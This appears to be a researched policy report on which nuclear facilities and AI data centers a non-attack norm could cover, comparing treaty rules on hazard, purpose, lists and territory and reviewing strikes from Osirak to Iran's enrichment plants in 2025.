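# Which nuclear sites and AI data centers a non-attack norm can cover

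## What is a non-attack norm, and which facilities are in question?

A non-attack norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, that states will not attack a given class of facility. Nuclear installations have had partial protection for almost fifty years. *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities* (Mayhew, 2025) traces the first written prohibitions to 1977, when states added two protocols to the Geneva Conventions, the core treaties on the protection of people in war. AI facilities entered the discussion much later. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes the strikes as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centers.

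The nuclear rules give power stations more protection than plants that could contribute to a weapons program. A parallel rule for AI would protect the commercial data centers that run finished models for customers, but not the clusters where companies and governments build the most advanced models.

### Norms and treaty rules

The political scientist Martha Finnemore uses a standard definition of a norm: "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity." Because the expectation must be collective, nobody can create a norm just by announcing a good rule, as Finnemore (2017) points out in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*. The United States argued against commercial cyber espionage for years, but a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other large economies agreed. A norm also has to specify who should do what. "Information ought to be free"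 is a principle rather than a norm because it assigns no duty to anyone.

Unlike a norm, a treaty rule binds only the states that join the treaty, whether or not they believe in it. Norms and treaty rules often go together, since governments write treaties partly to create shared expectations, but either can exist without the other. Finnemore's example of a state that joined a treaty without sharing the norm behind it is Saudi Arabia, a party to the convention on discrimination against women. The difference matters in practice for attacks on facilities, because Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on international armed conflict. They are bound instead by customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law.

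The closest existing model for a voluntary norm about digital infrastructure is a set of 11 norms on how states use information technology, which a United Nations expert group agreed on in 2015. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) traces the debate over them in a UN working group that met from 2021 to 2025. Most states that spoke wanted to put the existing norms into practice. A few, among them Pakistan, Iran and Nicaragua, argued that voluntary norms were inadequate to the threat, and Russia submitted a draft concept for a binding convention. Neither side won. Under the agreed UN language, kept by the Cyber Policy Portal, norms do not replace binding obligations or seek to prohibit conduct that international law otherwise allows. A norm that spared data centers which an enemy may lawfully bomb would therefore have to go further than the cyber norms.

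### Two legal questions

Any attack on a facility in another country raises two separate legal questions.

One question is whether the attacking state may use force at all. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bars states from using or threatening force against one another's territory or independence. The two main exceptions are self-defense under Article 51 and action that the Security Council authorizes. Lawyers disagree about whether and when a state may act in self-defense before it is attacked, and they disagree most about preventive strikes, which aim to stop a threat that is not yet imminent.

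Once a state is fighting, the law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, governs what it may hit. An attacker may aim only at military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Everything else is a civilian object. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March 2026, stresses that this division is binary, so "dual-use" sites, which serve both civilian and military ends, are not a third category. Even against a military objective, the attacker must take feasible precautions and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the advantage it expects.

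Lawyers keep the two questions strictly separate, so the same rules bind both sides. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives several reasons. The law of war exists for situations in which a state may already have broken the Charter. The people being bombed are not to blame for that breach. And warring states never agree on who the aggressor is, so a law that protected only the victim's side would in practice protect nobody.

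An attack can therefore comply with the Charter but break the law of war, or the reverse. A state that bombs a neighbor's warhead factory without any claim to self-defense breaks the Charter, even though the factory is a military objective. A state acting in lawful self-defense breaks the law of war if it bombs a data center that serves only banks and shops. A preventive strike in peacetime must comply with both, because the law of war applies as soon as one state engages in hostilities with another. So would any armed attack under MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

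### Nuclear sites, by closeness to a weapon

A simple nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and for most countries getting that material is the hard part. One can rank nuclear sites by how close they come to supplying it.

A power reactor splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to generate electricity. Its fuel is usually 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, a concentration far too low for a bomb. The reactor creates plutonium as it runs, but it stays locked inside intensely radioactive spent fuel.

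A research reactor is smaller than a power reactor and makes neutrons for experiments or for producing medical isotopes. Some research reactors use highly enriched fuel, and some designs produce plutonium well suited to weapons. Osirak in Iraq, which Israel destroyed in 1981, was a research reactor.

An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, now mostly with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed. Uranium enriched to a few percent is reactor fuel, and uranium enriched to about 90 percent is bomb material. Governments disagree more about enrichment plants, such as Iran's at Natanz, than about any other class of facility, because largely the same equipment makes both products.

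A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel and separates out the plutonium. The operator can use the plutonium in new reactor fuel or give it to weapon makers, who don't need to enrich it.

The warhead plant is at the far end of the range. Workers there shape the metal and assemble it with explosives, and the plant has no civilian use.

The order is rough. For example, a small research reactor that runs on low-enriched fuel may hold less material of interest to a bomb maker than the spent-fuel pond of a large power station.

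### What safeguards can and cannot show

Most of these sites can be used for peaceful or non-peaceful purposes. International safeguards are meant to check which. *Safeguards explained*, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), defines them as technical measures by which the agency independently checks that states do not misuse nuclear facilities or divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. A safeguarded facility is one that a state has declared to the IAEA and that is subject to these checks.

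Safeguards consist mainly of accounting for nuclear material. A state reports how much it has and where. IAEA inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, measure the material, take environmental samples, and leave tamper-proof seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol to their safeguards agreement (unrelated to Additional Protocol I of the Geneva Conventions). It lets inspectors look for undeclared activities, usually on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already at the site. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals checked in 2025.

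All this concerns material and equipment, not what a government intends to do with them. In June 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran had enough material for several warheads but that there was no "tangible proof" of a plan to make one, Fox News reported. Both statements could be true, and people who wanted opposite policies could each quote one of them. Mohamed ElBaradei, an earlier head of the agency, drew the practical conclusion in an interview with Time: "The best way to deal with bad intentions is to control capability."

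Safeguards also depend on access. The IAEA concluded in 2025 that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear program until the early 2000s, and could not determine whether the material involved was still outside safeguards. Even a declared site can go uninspected. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025, but according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), it had still not let inspectors in by November 2026. The plant is formally a safeguarded facility, but nobody outside Iran has verified what it holds. Gaps in monitoring are also hard to repair. An account from Georgia Tech of North Korea's expulsion of inspectors in 2009 describes how confidence in a site is lost once the seals are broken and the cameras are gone, because observation has been interrupted.

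### Training, inference and the sites that do them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training is the computation that sets or improves the weights. To train a language model, for instance, a developer runs an enormous body of text through linked AI chips for weeks or months. At each step, the system predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

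Inference is the computation that runs the finished model. For example, when a lawyer pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks which clauses allow early termination, chips in a data center use the model's weights to compute an answer within seconds, without changing the weights.

Four kinds of site matter for a non-attack norm. The simplest is the general cloud center, which rents storage and computing to any customer and does much work unrelated to AI. When a cloud center in Strasbourg burned in 2021, more than 3.6 million webpages went down. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) cites this figure to show how much civilian life can depend on a single building.

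An inference data center holds AI chips that mainly run models for customers. A frontier training cluster is a large set of such chips that its owner uses to train the most capable AI systems. Very fast connections let the chips work together on one model. Size alone does not distinguish the two kinds of facility. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define large-scale use of AI computing as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months. They chose this threshold to include mass deployment of models as well as their development.

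A military computing site serves armed forces, for example by processing intelligence, supporting planning or running the software behind weapons. Some sites do only military work, but armed forces also rent computing from commercial providers, and UNIDIR warns that the same data centers handle both military and civilian work. The United States limits this sharing for its own data by requiring contractors to keep it inside the country or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorizes otherwise, according to Just Security.

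This second list differs from the nuclear one in two ways. Its four categories describe jobs, and one campus can do several of them, whereas a power reactor cannot enrich uranium. The nuclear facilities also raise fears about a single product, while the AI sites raise two kinds of fear. A military computing site is dangerous to an enemy because of what it does in the current war. A frontier training cluster worries rivals because of what its next model might be able to do, even though it may have no military customers.

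### Could a rule sort sites by what the chips are doing?

No treaty now gives AI facilities special protection. The Just Security analysis of the Gulf strikes relies on the general targeting rules, which also apply to warehouses and bridges. The ICRC's *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (April 2026) notes that no treaty on the law of war even mentions data explicitly. The 11 cyber norms are voluntary and concern states' use of information technology, so they do not cover drone strikes. In the summer of 2026, protection for data centers was still a subject for study. The ICRC addressed the UN's new Global Mechanism on information technology and security on July 30, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Global Mechanism on ICTs*. It wanted the Mechanism's working groups to examine the protection of data centers, according to CADE's *ICRC calls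 for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*.

Nuclear precedents for a non-attack norm define the facilities they cover in four ways: by hazard, by purpose, by list and by territory. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I protects nuclear power stations because an attack could release radiation. Resolutions of the IAEA's General Conference condemn attacks on facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes". India and Pakistan exchange lists each year with the coordinates of the sites that neither may attack, whether or not those sites are peaceful. The African nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty covers nuclear installations anywhere in the zone.

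A rule that protected inference but not frontier training would classify sites by what their chips are used for. Of the four nuclear methods, classification by purpose is the closest to this and the hardest to check from outside. A satellite can confirm that a building stands at the listed coordinates or inside a zone, but not whether its chips are being used for inference or training. The operator may also be able to switch between the two without altering the building.

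## Which nuclear facilities do the existing rules cover?

Every existing rule against attacking nuclear sites covers running power reactors, but the rules differ on other sites. The best-known treaty leaves out enrichment plants, even those the IAEA inspects regularly, while the agreement between India and Pakistan covers plants that could supply either side's bombs. States have decided which sites a rule covers by hazard, purpose, territory or a list, and none of these methods includes a site simply because it is under safeguards.

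### Hazard: Articles 56 and 15

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I covers three kinds of installation whose destruction could release water or radiation: "dams, dykes and nuclear electrical generating stations". Article 15 of Additional Protocol II, the companion treaty for civil wars, repeats the list. Research reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants do not supply electricity, so on the ordinary reading of "electrical generating stations" they fall outside both articles, however much radioactive material they hold.

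A power station is normally a civilian object, which an attacker must leave alone anyway. The special rule in Article 56 matters once the station has become a military objective, or once troops or weapons have moved in beside it. Even then, an attack is unlawful if it "may cause the release of dangerous forces" and, through that release, "severe losses among the civilian population". *Dangerous forces* (Zeith and Giorgou, 2022), by two legal advisers at the ICRC, contrasts this with the general rule of proportionality, under which a large enough military gain can outweigh considerable civilian harm. Article 56 applies without any such weighing, so if the release and the losses are both foreseeable, the attacker must not attack, whatever the station is worth to the enemy.

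Lawyers read the word "may" differently. In *Attacking Dams* (Lieber Institute, 2022), the military lawyer Michael Schmitt says the drafters chose it over "is likely" so that the rule would cover releases that are foreseeable but not probable. He thinks it would go too far to read "may" as any possibility at all. The ICRC lawyers Zeith and Giorgou say the attacker must establish that the strike cannot cause such a release. They would have the attacker consider the choice of weapon, the state of the plant's safety systems, its outside power supply and the number of people nearby, and also count deaths that radiation causes years later. Suppose an air force wants to hit an ammunition dump 500 meters from a reactor. Zeith and Giorgou would require it to first rule out that a stray bomb could disable the cooling and cause a deadly release, while Schmitt would require it to hold off only if such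 an accident is realistically foreseeable.

Writers also disagree about whether to judge an attack by its possible or its actual effects. In January 1991 American aircraft bombed the research reactors at Tuwaitha in Iraq. *Protecting Nuclear Facilities from Military Attack*, an article from 1992, argues that Article 56 would not have prohibited those attacks even if it had applied to the reactors, since little or no radioactivity escaped. Carlson, in *Prohibition of military attacks on nuclear facilities*, calls this kind of reasoning a distortion, because the rule depends on what an attack may cause, not what it did cause. Carlson's argument is stronger, because a commander has to apply the rule before attacking.

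A reactor that has never run contains almost none of the radioactive products that make an accident dangerous, so an attack on it can rarely cause the release that Article 56 requires for protection. Mayhew points out that Osirak, the two reactors at Bushehr in Iran and al-Kibar in Syria were not yet operating when aircraft struck them. The hazard rule therefore gave them little or no protection.

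Protection under Article 56 can also lapse. A power station loses it if the station provides electricity in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Zeith and Giorgou set a high bar for each adjective:

- "Regular" excludes accidental or sporadic supply.
- "Significant" means that the electricity has a real and important effect on the operation.
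- "Direct" means a close and immediate link. Feeding a national grid from which the army also draws power does not count, and neither does supplying an arms factory.

The attacker must also have no other way to stop the supply, but it can usually cut the power lines instead. Carlson still finds the exception troubling, because the same article entitles civilians to all the protection of international law while permitting an attack that could kill many of them. In Völkerrechtsblog's *From Iran to Zaporizhzhia* (2026), the legal scholar Janakan Muthukumar worries more about how governments will use the exception. A state could claim that soldiers on the site, or the plant's general strategic value, meet the threshold. Muthukumar would require evidence about the particular plant and systems under attack.

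Article 15, the civil-war version, has no exception. This is surprising because governments usually accept fewer limits on how they fight rebels than on how they fight one another. Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, gave the American explanation in 1987. The military sees many situations in wars between states in which it may need to destroy part of an electricity grid, including a nuclear station, but it expects no such need in internal wars. However, Article 15 applies only when the rebels control enough territory to sustain military operations, so it does not apply merely because a group briefly seizes a power station.

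### Why the list stayed short

The negotiators of the 1970s limited the list on purpose. According to the Lieber Institute analysis, several states sought broader coverage, including of oil storage sites, but did not get it. Carlson writes that power stations were at first only an example, and that the negotiators could not agree to extend the text to other facilities. However, the proposal mentioned in the Lieber analysis concerned oil, so it is unclear how hard anyone pressed to include research reactors or enrichment plants. The military motive is easier to document. In *How can we protect nuclear facilities?*, Castelli quotes Walter Slocombe, a Pentagon official, who wrote in 1977 that the complicated conditions were necessary "to adequately preserve essential military requirements while still preserving a degree of protection".

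States argued about other nuclear sites directly in the 1980s, during talks on a treaty against radiological weapons at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Sweden proposed a ban on attacking facilities that held enough radioactive material to cause mass destruction if it escaped. The proposal still selected sites by the hazard they posed, and it set minimum sizes. The reactors at Tuwaitha that the United States later bombed, at 5 megawatts and 500 kilowatts, would have been too small to qualify. Castelli reports that members of the European Community opposed the plan as too ambitious and as an obstacle to wider arms control. The United States objected that it would shelter genuine military objectives.

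Those talks also raised a problem that a test based only on hazard cannot resolve. Some of the facilities with the most dangerous contents, most clearly reprocessing plants, could also supply a weapons program. Carlson recounts a suggestion to protect only sites under IAEA safeguards. Nobody pursued it, and safeguards have never come closer to being the legal criterion.

### Purpose: "devoted to peaceful purposes"

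In 1983, after Israel bombed Osirak, the IAEA's General Conference, in which all the agency's member states sit, declared that all armed attacks on nuclear installations "devoted to peaceful purposes" should be explicitly banned. This wording covers far more facilities than Article 56, because research reactors, enrichment plants and half-built power stations can all be devoted to peaceful purposes. The titles of the later texts, from 1990 and 2009, expressly include facilities under construction.

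The Conference was less consistent about what the law already required. The 1983 declaration called for a new prohibition, which suggests that the existing ones were not enough. In 1985 the Conference said that any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility, or threat of one, would violate the principles of the UN Charter, international law and the IAEA Statute. Yet in the same resolution it urged states "once again" to work for binding rules. It reaffirmed these views in 1990 and recalled them in a 2009 decision, after the destruction of al-Kibar. If a government quotes the Conference to argue that an attack was illegal, a government defending the attack can reply that states were still asking for a rule.

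None of these texts is binding. Mayhew treats them as political pressure, which had limits even at its height. In 1981 the Conference suspended technical assistance to Israel, but a resolution the next year to suspend Israel's membership rights failed because it did not get the required two thirds of the votes. The 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty called on all states to abide by the 2009 decision. The 2020 review conference, delayed until August 2022, failed to agree on a final text because of wording about the Zaporizhzhia power plant in Ukraine.

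The phrase "devoted to peaceful purposes" comes with no test for deciding which facilities qualify. The closest thing to one is in the 1990 resolution, where the Conference described IAEA safeguards as "a reliable means of verifying the peaceful uses of nuclear energy". That makes safeguards evidence of a peaceful purpose but not a condition of protection, and it leaves open who decides when the evidence is disputed.

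### List: India and Pakistan

On 31 December 1988, India and Pakistan each agreed not to take any action aimed at destroying or damaging "any nuclear installation or facility in the other country". The agreement has no exception for military use and requires no proof of peaceful purpose. Its definition includes power and research reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and establishments that store significant quantities of radioactive materials. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so the agreement can protect plants that supply their bombs.

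On January 1 each year, the foreign ministries of India and Pakistan each give the other country's diplomats a list of their own country's nuclear facilities, with coordinates. The agreement entered into force in January 1991 and the first exchange followed a year later, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026). The exchange of January 2026 was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). It took place even though the two countries had fought for four days the previous May.

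Nobody verifies the lists, and NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* notes that each side has questioned whether the other's is complete. NTI describes the listed sites as civilian, whereas Mayhew writes that the reporting duty applies to facilities "whether peaceful or not". The treaty's wording supports Mayhew, but the governments do not publish the lists, so outsiders cannot tell which weapons-related plants appear on them. Leaving a plant off the list keeps its location secret, but it also means the other side has no coordinates to avoid.

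The agreement between India and Pakistan probably works because it protects listed sites whether or not their purpose is peaceful, even though this looks unprincipled. A test of peaceful purpose would have required each government to judge the other's weapons program, or to let someone else do so. With a list, each side needs to know only where the sites are. NTI reports that India repeatedly proposed adding civilian and economic targets and that Pakistan refused each time.

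### Territory: the Treaty of Pelindaba

Article 11 of the Treaty of Pelindaba, which set up the African nuclear-weapon-free zone, is also unqualified. Each party promises not to carry out or support "any action aimed at an armed attack" on nuclear installations in the zone, whatever the weapon. Coverage depends on location, with no exception for installations that supply electricity for military use and no need for a government to show that an attack would release radiation.

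The parties could make so broad a promise because they had already given up nuclear weapons. No weapons plant can lawfully exist in the zone, so they had little reason to limit protection to peaceful sites. Mayhew argues that other nuclear-weapon-free zones should copy Article 11, since their members have no weapons facilities either. So far no other zone has done so.

Article 11 binds only the African states that joined the treaty, so it mainly restrains neighbors and places no obligation on states outside the continent. Mayhew suggests new protocols in which outside states would pledge not to target facilities in a zone.

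### Six sites under the four methods

The table shows whether the wording of each rule covers each of six kinds of site. For the three treaties, "yes" means the site is protected from states that have joined. For the IAEA texts, it means only political support.

| Site | Hazard: Article 56 | Purpose: IAEA texts | List: India-Pakistan | Territory: Pelindaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating power reactor | Yes, unless the exception for military power supply applies | Yes, if peaceful | Yes | Yes |
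| Reactor under construction | Rarely, since it has little or nothing to release | Yes, if peaceful | Unclear; the definition does not mention construction | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Research reactor | No, on the prevailing reading | Yes, if peaceful | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguarded enrichment plant | No, on the prevailing reading | Yes, if peaceful; safeguards are evidence of this | Yes | Yes |
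| Secret reactor | Only if it is a power station and could release radiation | Doubtful, since secrecy undermines the claim of peaceful purpose | Yes on the wording, but the other side may not know where it is | Yes on the wording |
| Warhead plant | No | No | Probably, if it holds nuclear material | The wording may reach it, but the treaty bans such a plant |

Safeguards don't change the outcome in any of the columns. Under the IAEA texts, they serve as evidence in an enrichment plant's favor. Under the three treaties, an inspected plant has the same status as an uninspected one.

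Under all three treaties, an attacker can apply the basic rule by checking what type of facility it faces or where the facility stands, without deciding what the operator ultimately wants it for. The one method that depends on purpose has produced only non-binding texts. This is partly because the General Conference cannot legislate on armed attacks, but states have had more than forty years to turn its language into a treaty and have not done so. In 2005 they did accept a similar phrase in a binding text, by amending the convention on the physical protection of nuclear material to cover facilities used for peaceful purposes. That amendment deals with sabotage by non-state groups, and Mayhew notes that it expressly excludes what armed forces do in armed conflict.

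Article 56 contains one test of how a station is used, in its exception for stations that supply electricity to the military. The test is hard to apply because, as Zeith and Giorgou acknowledge, it is difficult to tell which station's power is reaching the army in a connected grid.

### What protects the sites that the special rules leave out

A site marked "no" in the table is still protected from attack if it is a civilian object, because the general law of war protects all civilian objects, whether or not they could release anything dangerous. This covers a research reactor that makes medical isotopes and an empty reactor hall. If in doubt, the attacker must presume that a site is civilian. This protection is weaker than Article 56 in one respect, because it ends when the site becomes a military objective. The attacker then has to follow only the rules on proportionality and precautions.

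Lawyers disagree about whether the existing rules cover enrichment plants. One dispute is whether Article 56 covers only the three kinds of installation it lists. In *Beyond the Reactor* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann report that the legal scholar Robert Kolb reads these as examples, which would allow the article to cover other dangerous plants. Dumont and Budelmann reject this view because the word "namely" is hard to read as "for example", and because the failed attempt to add oil storage during the negotiations would have been pointless if the list had been open.

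The more important dispute is whether an enrichment plant is a civilian object. Dumont and Budelmann first presume that Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow were civilian, since they were not formally under military command. But Iran was reportedly enriching uranium to around 60 percent, far above the level of power-reactor fuel. From this they infer that military use was likely and even intended, and they conclude that the plants were lawful targets.

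The argument is weakest where it infers an intention to build a weapon from the enriched uranium. The head of the IAEA knew about this uranium and saw no tangible proof of a plan to build a weapon. High enrichment leaves fewer peaceful explanations but doesn't rule them all out, because some research reactors also run on highly enriched fuel.

The result also depends on how much evidence a lawyer demands. Yoram Dinstein has argued that railways and bridges become military objectives as soon as a war starts, because armies could use them. If that view extends to enrichment, even a plant that makes only reactor fuel might be a target on the first day. Schmitt requires a reasonable likelihood of military use, and others look for an intention to use the object for military advantage. On these stricter views, a plant that has only produced uranium enriched to 4 percent under inspection should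 be protected, and one that has moved to 60 percent may not be.

Customary law adds a duty of care. *Works and Installations Containing Dangerous Forces (Rule 42)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), part of the ICRC's study of customary law, requires "particular care" when a state attacks a dam, a dyke or a nuclear power station, to avoid releasing dangerous forces and causing severe civilian losses. The rule names the same three kinds of site as Article 56, but Dumont and Budelmann argue that its purpose extends to other dangerous installations. An enrichment plant poses less of a radiation risk than a reactor, but it holds uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moisture to form toxic compounds that can drift on the wind. In their view, an attacker must therefore take extra precautions but need not call off the attack.

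### States outside Protocol I

Additional Protocol I has 174 parties, but Article 56 applies only when the states on both sides of a war have joined the protocol. The Lieber Institute analysis gives the example of an American ally that has joined and fights Iran, which has not. The ally would have no obligation under Article 56 toward Iran's dams, and the same is true of the Iranian nuclear power station at Bushehr. The United States, Israel and Iran were all outside the protocol during the 2025 strikes on Iran, so any protection for even a working power reactor, the one nuclear site that Article 56 plainly covers, had to come from customary law.

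Iran, Pakistan and the United States have signed the protocol without ratifying it. Carlson argues that signatories still have a duty not to defeat the protocol's object and purpose. The general law of treaties does impose this duty, but it is vague, and the United States has made clear that it does not regard Article 56 as binding.

The American objection is military. Matheson argued in 1987 that the armed forces must keep the option of destroying parts of an enemy's power grid, including nuclear stations. According to the Lieber Institute analysis, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual still reflected that position in 2022 and also denied that Article 56 or Article 15 had become customary law. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol II either, although the Reagan administration sent it to the Senate in 1987 and saw no need for a reservation to Article 15. American forces must still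 follow the ordinary rules on civilian objects, proportionality and precautions, but Washington rejects a prohibition that would apply even when an attack satisfies all of those rules.

Some American experts disagree. George Aldrich, the chief US negotiator of the protocol, publicly answered the administration's case against ratifying it, including the objections to Article 56. After Russia's attacks on Ukrainian power plants, speakers at a workshop held by NPEC, an American nonproliferation research group, discussed adopting the protocol's limits as national policy. Such a policy would not need ratification, but a later government could easily drop it.

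### Proposals to widen the scope

Some proposals would protect more sites but still choose them by hazard. Carlson would consider extending the protocols to large research reactors, reprocessing plants and stores of spent fuel and high-level waste, because all of these could release substantial radiation. The ICRC's *How humanitarian law applies to armed conflict and nuclear power plants* suggests that warring parties could make further agreements to cover chemical plants and oil refineries, or set up demilitarized zones. Article 56 urges states to make such agreements.

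Muthukumar's article in Völkerrechtsblog proposes grading sites under existing law by the harm an attack could cause. The top grade would include operating power plants, the most dangerous spent-fuel pools, and some reprocessing and waste sites. Armed forces would observe a strong presumption against attacking the cooling, containment and emergency power at these sites. Many small research reactors, and spent fuel in dry casks, would stay under the ordinary rules. Before any strike that affected a high-hazard site, the attacker would have to write down how radiation might escape and what alternatives it had considered. This scheme could improve decisions without a new treaty, provided governments adopt it in their targeting guidance.

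Hazard-based proposals, however far they are extended, do little to protect an unfinished reactor or an enrichment plant that an enemy fears because of what it produces. Protecting those sites requires a rule based on purpose. Mayhew sketches a fourth protocol to the Geneva Conventions that would prohibit attacks on all peaceful nuclear facilities and set criteria for what counts as peaceful. Mayhew does not expect states to agree on it soon, and suggests a non-binding code of conduct or more agreements on the India-Pakistan model in the meantime. Castelli sees an obstacle deeper than the present political climate, which is that influential governments have come to treat attacks on nuclear sites as a way to counter the spread of nuclear weapons, and a blanket ban would rule that out.

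Criteria for a peaceful nuclear facility would be hard to write, even for governments that wanted them. Mayhew suggests one could describe such a facility as a civilian object. That is circular in the cases that matter, because parties to a dispute about an enrichment plant already disagree about whether it is a civilian object.

Safeguards would give a firmer test, but using them raises two problems. First, the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires comprehensive safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons, so a strict safeguards test could leave out ordinary power stations in the United States, Russia or China. Second, negotiators would have to decide whether declaring a site is enough or whether it must actually be inspected. Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan is declared but uninspected, so it would qualify only if declaration were enough. If the rule required actual inspection, a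 government that shut inspectors out would lose protection for the site. A government might also lose it if bombing had driven the inspectors away, unless the drafters added a clause for that case.

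## Has civilian, safeguarded status protected nuclear sites in practice?

Civilian status and regular inspection have not reliably protected nuclear sites. Since 1980, states have bombed safeguarded research reactors, unfinished power reactors and enrichment plants, and the Security Council has condemned only one of these attacks. No attack has yet breached a reactor at a working power station, although in 2026 a projectile landed 350 meters from one in Iran. The sites attackers have spared fit the hazard-based rule of Article 56 more closely than they fit the IAEA's broader language about peaceful purposes.

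### Osirak, 1980 and 1981

Osirak was a French-built research reactor at the Tuwaitha nuclear center near Baghdad. It was under safeguards but unfinished when Iranian jets bombed it on 30 September 1980, in the second week of the Iran-Iraq War. Iran feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make a bomb. The damage was minor, and the Security Council passed no resolution about the raid.

Israel destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, giving the same fear as its reason and claiming self-defense. This time the Security Council responded within two weeks. In Resolution 487 it unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter and a threat to the whole safeguards system, and called on Israel to refrain from such attacks in future. In *Echoes of the Past*, Castelli (2025) explains that so many governments agreed because Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and was, as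 far as anyone knew, complying with its safeguards agreement. Israel was also outside the treaty and attacked when the two countries were not actively at war.

The penalties were much weaker than the condemnation. The IAEA's General Conference only suspended technical assistance to Israel and rejected its credentials for the 1982 session. Castelli describes how American diplomats lobbied delegates one by one before the failed vote to suspend Israel's membership, and warned that the United States might pull back from the agency.

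### Bushehr, 1984 to 1987

Iraq bombed the two unfinished power reactors at Bushehr, on Iran's Gulf coast, several times between 1984 and 1987. Iran had a safeguards agreement and intended the plant to produce electricity. The raids were part of a long war in which each side attacked the other's infrastructure.

In April 1985, after Iraq attacked an Iranian reactor, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization wrote to the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, that the agency was either "totally impotent" in applying its own resolutions or biased. Blix cited Article 56 and the General Conference's 1983 declaration in his reply, but he saw no grounds for a special meeting of the agency's Board, noting that the reactor was "not yet completed" and contained "no fissionable material". He thus answered a complaint about an attack on a peaceful site by pointing out that the site was not dangerous.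 According to Castelli, neither the UN nor the IAEA ever directly condemned Iraq's strikes.

### Tuwaitha, 1991

American aircraft bombed Tuwaitha in January 1991, at the start of the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The two research reactors there were operating and under safeguards. (Lawfare overlooks this case when it calls the American strikes of June 2025 the first on operating nuclear facilities.) The United States wanted to destroy Iraq's ability to build nuclear weapons, and it was fighting with the Security Council's authorization. Four months earlier, the IAEA General Conference had passed its 1990 resolution on attacks against nuclear installations. The Security Council passed no resolution like Resolution 487 after the bombing.

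After the war, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons program, partly at Tuwaitha, near the reactors they had been visiting. According to *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a paper from the British defense research institute RUSI, Washington gave less weight to the IAEA's findings from then on. In March 2003 the IAEA reported finding no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program, but the United States invaded anyway.

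### Al-Kibar, 2007

Israel destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria in September 2007. American officials later described it as a nearly finished reactor of a type suited to making plutonium for weapons. Syria had not declared it to the IAEA, so it was the only target in this record with no safeguards. Israel did not acknowledge the attack until 2018, and few governments protested. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, which made it awkward for Syria to complain about an attack on a peaceful nuclear site. In 2011 the IAEA's Board reported Syria to the Security Council for building the reactor in secret, but took no step against Israel.

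### Iran's enrichment plants, 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Their main nuclear targets were the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the site at Isfahan, where Iran converts uranium into gas for centrifuges. Iran had declared all three sites, and inspectors were visiting them until the war began. Israel said it could not allow Iran to develop atomic weapons and feared Iran was close to doing so, according to Naharnet's *Iran withdraws resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites following US pressure*.

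The day before the first strikes, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Yet in the report behind that decision, the agency said it had "no credible indication" of a continuing secret weapons program. RUSI doubts that the Board's decision triggered the strikes, since Israel cited its own intelligence.

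The first strikes on Natanz destroyed the above-ground part of a pilot enrichment plant and the site's electricity supply, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi updates IAEA board on situation at Iran's nuclear sites*. Iran's regulator told the IAEA that the American attack on all three sites caused no increase in radiation outside them, according to the agency's *Update on Developments in Iran (4)* (2025). President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the program, but Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, reports early intelligence assessments that they might have set it back by only months.

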